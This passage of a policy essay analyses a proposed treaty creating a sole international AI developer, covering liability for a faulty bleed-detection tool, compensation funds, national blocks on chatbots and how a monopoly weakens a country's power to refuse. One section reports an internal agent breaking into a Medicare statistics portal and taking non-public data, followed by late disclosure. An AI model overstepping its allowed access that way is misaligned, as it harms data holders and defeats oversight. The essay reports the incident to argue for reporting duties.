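In Germany, a notified body would certify the tool for the whole EU, and would probably put it in one of the two highest risk classes because a missed bleed can kill. Notified bodies can make unannounced visits to a device maker's suppliers where appropriate, but immunity might let the developer turn the auditors away. If it did, the notified body would have to decide whether the Munich firm's own tests were enough. A German patient harmed by the tool could rely on the new directive.

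Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board could rely partly on the American or European assessment and concentrate on how the tool performs in Kenyan hospitals. The patient's position would be weaker than in Germany. Kenyan courts broadly follow the English law of negligence, so she would probably have to prove that the hospital or the firm had been careless, with little access to evidence about the model. She could sue the German firm in Munich, but a German court would normally apply Kenyan law to a product sold and used in Kenya, so she would not get the advantages of the EU directive.

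### Liability for faults that local firms cannot correct

The main weakness of this indirect route is that the firms a regulator can reach may be unable to inspect or correct the model. Suppose the developer updates the model and the tool goes from missing 5% of bleeds to missing 12%, mostly on scans from older machines. Hospitals use the tool on 10,000 scans a week, of which 500 show a bleed, so it misses 35 more patients every week. The Munich firm discovers the problem after three weeks, when 105 more patients have waited in the ordinary queue. If a third of them suffer lasting harm and each claims €900,000, the firm faces claims of €31.5 million.

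The firm would have trouble defending claims under the directive. It could not argue that the tool was safe when first sold, because a maker remains liable for faulty updates within its control, including those it has agreed to let a supplier install. If the patient's case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume that there was one. The firm could try to rebut the presumption, but the developer might hold the necessary evidence.

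The firm might have a defence, because a maker is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If only the developer's confidential tests had revealed the defect, the firm could argue that this knowledge was not available to anyone else. If a court agreed, the patient could not recover damages from the firm, because the developer had kept its results secret.

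After paying the patients, the firm would normally try to recover the money from the developer, but immunity would probably prevent this. Carmakers had a similar problem with Takata, a Japanese company that made defective airbag inflators. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and the carmakers had to pay for much of one of the largest recalls in history. They could buy replacement inflators from Takata's competitors, whereas the Munich firm might have no other model to switch to.

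There is still good reason to make local firms liable. The Munich firm chose to use a general-purpose model for emergency medicine, and it could have run each new version on a few hundred stored scans before releasing it to hospitals. A test on 500 bleeds would probably have shown the change, since the old version would have missed about 25 and the new one about 60. A firm that expects to pay for missed bleeds has a strong reason to run such tests. But it has no similar way to prevent faults that its tests cannot reveal, or to correct the faults they do reveal.

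An indemnity would deal with part of this problem. The developer would promise in its contracts to reimburse local firms for harm caused by the model, while each firm would pay for harm caused by its own instructions, filters or advertising. The parties would need records of each request and answer to tell the two kinds of harm apart. The contract would also have to provide for binding arbitration, because a firm could not sue to enforce the promise if the developer had immunity. UN agencies already accept arbitration in many of their commercial contracts.

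Indemnities would give the developer a financial reason to correct its models. They would not help people who have no local firm to claim from, such as users of the developer's own chatbot. A patient in Kenya who sued a local firm would still have to win her case before the indemnity mattered.

A compensation fund could help both groups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, created one for people in 92 low- and middle-income countries who suffered serious side effects from its vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove fault, and a small levy on each dose helped to pay for the fund. An AI treaty could put a similar levy on the developer's sales. If those sales were €2 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise €20 million a year. If the Munich firm had €10 million of insurance, the fund would need almost 13 months' income to pay the remaining €21.5 million,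 so it would need reserves or insurance of its own. Paying claims without investigating them could also leave a fault undetected, so the fund should pass every claim to the regulators.

A duty to share information would prevent some of the harm. The treaty could require the developer to give local firms its test results before each update and let them keep using the older version. If the developer's tests had shown more missed bleeds on older machines, the Munich firm could have refused the update before any hospital received it.

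### The Medicare breach and the duty to report

Some incidents involve no local firm. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. No Australian company had bought, sold or used the agent, so nobody in the country could have raised the alarm or answered a regulator's questions.

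The breach happened on 18 June in the US (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI waited until it had finished its investigation to share its findings, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary ones sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). At most 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the later delay but none of the earlier one. Shortening the earlier delay would also require a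 duty on the developer to monitor its agents while they work.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It noted that developers can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks better than anyone else, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

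Australia might be unable to collect such a penalty from the international developer even as a founding member under MacAskill's draft, so the treaty itself would have to impose the reporting duty. It could require a short first report within 72 hours, with details to follow, and require each member state to name an office that reads these reports at all hours. If the fault could affect products already in use, the developer should also have to warn the firms that sell them, because often only those firms know which hospitals to contact.

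## Whether a country could make a refusal hold against a sole supplier

A regulator can stop a hospital from buying the developer's model, but a teenager at home can still use a chatbot that runs in another country. A government that wants to keep the model out altogether has to block both kinds of access. It also has to decide whether it can do without the model, because under the treaty nobody else could freely build one as capable.

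### National blocks on AI services

Governments have already blocked AI services run by private companies, or persuaded the companies to suspend them. The table compares five cases.

| Country and service | Legal basis | How long it lasted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | The GDPR | Four weeks | It gave people more information and more rights over their data |
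| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | The GDPR | The order had no end date | Nothing that satisfied the regulator before the order |
| South Korea, DeepSeek app downloads (2025) | Korean data protection law | Ten weeks | It added age checks and a privacy policy in Korean |
| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | The communications ministry's powers over online services | Three weeks | It promised stronger safeguards and limits on some features |
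| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Communications law | 12 days | It added safety measures |

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). Ten days earlier, the Garante had received a report of a data breach affecting users' conversations and subscribers' payment details (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*). OpenAI itself turned away visitors with Italian internet addresses, as the order didn't tell internet providers to block anything.

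The Garante then offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI had given more information to people in Europe and, in some cases, elsewhere. The Garante had therefore changed what some users outside Italy received.

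The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The two companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, according to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app was already missing from Italian app stores, but its website still worked, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. An international developer could make much the same argument with stronger legal support, because it would have immunity and the European Commission already treats international organisations as outside the GDPR.

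South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to cooperate. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app from 15 February 2025, though its website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to another company, Volcano, and that it had no age checks, although it claimed not to collect data from children under 14. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) adds that DeepSeek introduced age checks during the inspection. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

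Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, without needing the company's cooperation. In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexual images of women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and xAI, Grok's developer, on 3 and 8 January (TechNode Global, 2026). When the companies took no effective action, the regulator told internet providers to block Grok's website and app from 11 January (Newswav, *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*). It lifted the block on 23 January after confirming that X had added safety measures (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*).

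A member state could use Malaysia's method against an international developer. Internet providers are local firms with no immunity, so the government could act through them even if the developer did not accept that national law applied to it.

Indonesia had blocked Grok shortly before Malaysia did. It restored access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports that X had submitted a written commitment covering technical safeguards, limits on certain features and plans for handling incidents. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that authorities in these countries presented their restrictions as corrective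 and promised to restore access once the companies complied.

It is hard to tell how much of the change at X was due to the blocks. Britain had condemned Grok's images, and India had given xAI 72 hours to make changes and report back, according to Fortune (2026). The company had also limited image generation to paying subscribers before Malaysia acted. All these companies had competitors, so a long block could have sent their users elsewhere for good. An international developer with no competitors would have less reason to hurry, because its users would have nowhere else to go.

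More recent cases have been narrower. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reports that the Swedish government blocked ChatGPT and Claude in October 2026, but Sigmalive's *Ευρωπαϊκή χώρα μπλοκάρει ChatGPT και Claude στους κυβερνητικούς υπολογιστές* (2026) suggests that the block covered only government computers. Cedar News' *Estija perspėja gyventojus nesinaudoti trimis DI platformomis* (2026) reports that in November an Estonian ministry urged public bodies, companies and residents to stop using three AI platforms, but this warning was not binding.

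In September, Florida authorities asked a court to block ChatGPT over safety concerns (Dominican Republic Post, *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI's ChatGPT over safety issues*, 2026). Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, points out that American states can already restrict who uses AI, what it does and where people use it. A state would have to overcome the international developer's immunity to sue it, but could restrict local users without suing.

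### Ways round a block

After the first blocks on Grok, the chatbot's account on X posted an apology for the inconvenience and suggested using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person's internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

The best measurements of how people respond to a block come from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, then fell back over the next three days. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are.

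Kreitmeir and Raschky also followed more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. For the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release software. Other measures of their output did not change significantly. Releases then recovered, which the two economists attribute to people finding ways round the ban. But some developers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, and searches and Tor use do not show how many people reached it.

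*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a smaller effect, an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity immediately after the ban, but warns that evasion of the ban could lead to understating the effect of losing ChatGPT.

A country could probably keep a model out of its banks and hospitals even if many of its citizens went on using it at home. A student can install a VPN in a few minutes, but a hospital that used a banned model to read scans would leave records and could lose its licence or insurance. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no clear effect on developers who did not list an organisation, possibly because people working alone could get round it more easily than people on a company's network.

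The route by which a model reaches a country also affects how well a block works.

| Route | What a government can block | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Connections to the developer's servers, and the app in local app stores | People with VPNs, and other companies' products that use the model abroad |
| Locally hosted weights | The copy, by ordering the operator to switch it off | Access to copies in other countries, unless the government blocks that too |
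| Open weights | The best-known download sites | Copies that people already have or pass to one another |
| Finished products | Sales and imports | Products that people bring home from abroad, and updates that add the model to devices already sold |

Blocking one service can leave the same developer's technology available through another. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, while ChatGPT was unavailable. The order against DeepSeek left an even larger gap, because it applied only to two Chinese companies' handling of data. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an Italian firm could still run a copy of the model on its own machines. A government that objected to the model itself, rather than to how one company treated its users, would have to ban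 local firms from running copies and identify every product built on the model.

Locally hosted weights are the easiest to control. If each country had one authorised operator, as with Intelsat, switching off that operator's copy would remove the model from almost every lawful product in that country.

### What refusal costs when there is no rival

When South Korea suspended downloads of DeepSeek's app, Koreans could still use ChatGPT. A treaty that created a sole developer would remove such alternatives and ban the refusing country's own firms from building a replacement above the treaty's threshold. Under MacAskill's draft for Forethought, a member could ask for permission to train a larger model, but only from the organisation whose model it had just refused.

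The country would have to rely on smaller or older models, or on human staff. Smaller models might improve as researchers found ways to do more with less computation, but the organisation could respond by lowering the threshold.

Abecassis and colleagues describe a similar choice for countries that can't build the most advanced AI today. They can buy it from the US or China and become dependent, or use less of it and fall behind. Openly released models offer a partial alternative, because some nearly match the best closed models after about three months, though others take more than six. A monopoly would remove much of this alternative, since only the developer could publish the weights of a new model above the threshold without special permission.

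Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would be worth €1 billion a year to a country's hospitals and public offices. The developer charges €400 million a year and spends €100 million of that on running the model, so it would lose €300 million a year if the country refused the model. The model makes mistakes with elderly patients that cost the country €250 million a year. The country demands a correction, which would cost the developer €120 million a year.

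If there is a rival, it sells a slightly weaker model for the same price. That model is worth €900 million and doesn't make the mistakes. If there is no rival, the best alternative is an older program that is worth €250 million and costs €50 million. The table shows the country's annual gain after paying for the model and for any mistakes.

| What the country does | With a rival | Without a rival |
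|---|---|---|
| Accepts the uncorrected model | €350 million | €350 million |
| Refuses it and uses the best alternative | €500 million | €200 million |
| Gets the corrected model | €600 million | €600 million |

If there is a rival supplier, the country gains €150 million a year by refusing the model. The developer can predict this, and would rather spend €120 million on the correction than lose €300 million. Without a rival, refusing costs the country €150 million a year, so the developer can decline to make the correction and expect the country to accept the model anyway. It could also raise its price by almost €150 million before the country would prefer to go without the model.

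The country could still refuse a bad enough model from a sole supplier, but it would be better off doing so only if the model's mistakes cost more than €400 million a year. The threshold would be €100 million if there were a rival supplier. A monopoly would therefore often leave countries unable to refuse a model that was faulty but not disastrous.

A temporary refusal might work even when a permanent one would not. If the country held out for six months, it would lose €75 million and the developer would lose €150 million. If the developer then gave in, the country would gain €250 million a year. Even if the corrected model lasted only a year, a chance of success above 30% would make holding out worthwhile. The blocks on ChatGPT and Grok ended after a few weeks, when the developers made some concessions. But a sole supplier might hold out longer, because giving in to one country would encourage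 others to make demands.

### When the supplier refuses

A country that depends on one supplier can also lose the model against its will. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to disable AI models for all foreign nationals (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). Somebody had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government put export controls on both. Anthropic shut down access late on a Friday (Masnick, 2026).

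The US later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then, Anthropic had added a program that screens for attempts to exploit the models, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and foreign customers could use other companies' models in the meantime. An American government might be able to interrupt an international developer's service in the same way if the developer had data centres in the US, and its customers would have no other supplier. A treaty could forbid such interruptions and spread spare capacity among the other members. Without that protection, a country might hesitate to restrict a model for fear that the developer or its host would cut off the service in retaliation.

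### What countries could demand in return

The example may overstate the developer's power because it treats the country only as a customer. A member state would also help fund the developer, and some members would make the equipment it needs.

In MacAskill's draft for Forethought, the organisation would sell some of its equity in stages to pay for successive training runs. A government that planned to buy some could set conditions before each purchase. The draft also makes Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea founding members because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. MacAskill lists a threat to withhold such equipment among the ways to persuade the US to join.

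These countries would have the most leverage before they signed. One benefit to the US under MacAskill's proposal is a secure supply of chips. Once the Netherlands had promised that supply, it could not easily threaten to stop it over a faulty medical tool. A chip-making country that wanted a right to refuse models should therefore insist that the treaty include it.

The founders might also control the models physically. MacAskill suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Any four of the nine founders could then block decryption. But this safeguard is meant to stop the US from taking over the project, and using it to get better tests for elderly patients could deprive every country of the model.

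A treaty organisation also needs its members to see it as legitimate. If it cut off a country for restricting an unsafe hospital tool, other members would wonder whether it would do the same to them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint developer would find it harder than a single country to withhold its models outright, because its members would have different interests.

Small countries would gain the most from acting together. Suppose a country one tenth the size of the one in the example demands the same correction. The developer would lose only €30 million a year by refusing, but the correction would still cost €120 million because the work is the same whoever asks for it, so it would rather lose the customer. If five such countries made the demand together, the developer would stand to lose €150 million a year, more than the correction would cost. The countries would have to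 convince the developer that none of them would settle separately.

The EU has an advantage because it bargains as one market of about 450 million people. Google left the EU out when it expanded its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023, and Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had given it too little information. The regulator delayed the EU launch by about two months, until July, and got Google to give users more information and control and to agree to report back after three months.

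Other companies have responded to EU rules by withholding or delaying products. In June 2024 Apple announced that several new features, including Apple Intelligence, would not reach EU users that year, and blamed EU competition law. Apple Intelligence arrived on iPhones there in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch. In September 2024 Meta published the weights of models that could interpret images, but did not license EU companies or residents to use them directly. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built on the models.

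Apple and Meta took EU regulators seriously, but the EU still had to wait for Apple's software and do without a licence for Meta's models. It could wait fairly comfortably because other companies sold similar products. If a sole developer stayed out of the EU, the EU would have nothing comparable to use in the meantime, although the developer would lose one of its largest markets.

### Countries outside the treaty

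Most countries might never join the organisation. MacAskill's draft for Forethought would let non-members in good standing buy remote access to the models the organisation chose to open to them, trade in products developed by AI, and receive a share of the profits. The draft lists influence over the organisation's decisions as a benefit for members only. Non-members would hold some equity, and votes depend on equity, but the most natural reading is that they would have no vote.

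If Kenya stayed out of the treaty, it could refuse a model without breaking any commitment to the developer, because non-members would have promised nothing about their own markets. Refusal alone would not end Kenya's good standing, which depends on its own training runs and its conduct towards members. However, the organisation would decide by vote which non-members were in good standing, and Kenya could not vote against its own exclusion.

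Kenya's practical position would be weaker than a member's. Under the draft, only members could buy the most advanced chips, so Kenyan firms might struggle to run a powerful model in Kenya even if the developer licensed the weights to them. They would depend on remote access, which is the easiest kind for the developer to cut off. A country that lost its good standing would also lose all AI-related trade with the members.

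Non-members could still act together. If the countries of the East African Community all required test results in Swahili before approving a model, the developer might find it worthwhile to run the tests. If it didn't run them, each government would have to choose between no model and one that nobody had tested in its main language.

### Harm from countries that allow the model

Even a complete block would not stop people abroad from using the model against people in the country that refused it. Malaysia's communications minister told the news agency Bernama that the country had blocked Grok but not X. The block stopped only people in Malaysia who didn't use a VPN, so someone in another country could still use Grok to make a sexual image of a Malaysian woman and post it on X, where her colleagues in Kuala Lumpur could see it.

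The same is true of fraud and hacking. If Kenya blocked a model that could imitate voices, criminals in a country that allowed it could still phone pensioners in Nairobi and pretend to be their children. An Australian ban on using OpenAI's agents would not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because nobody in Australia was using the agent.

Refusing a model could also make a country less safe. Suppose the developer releases a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and Australia refuses it while most other countries accept it. Attackers abroad could use the model to look for weaknesses in Australian hospitals' networks, but the hospitals' security staff could not use it to find and repair them first. The government could reduce the danger by exempting those staff and its cybersecurity agency from the ban, as long as the developer was willing to supply only them.
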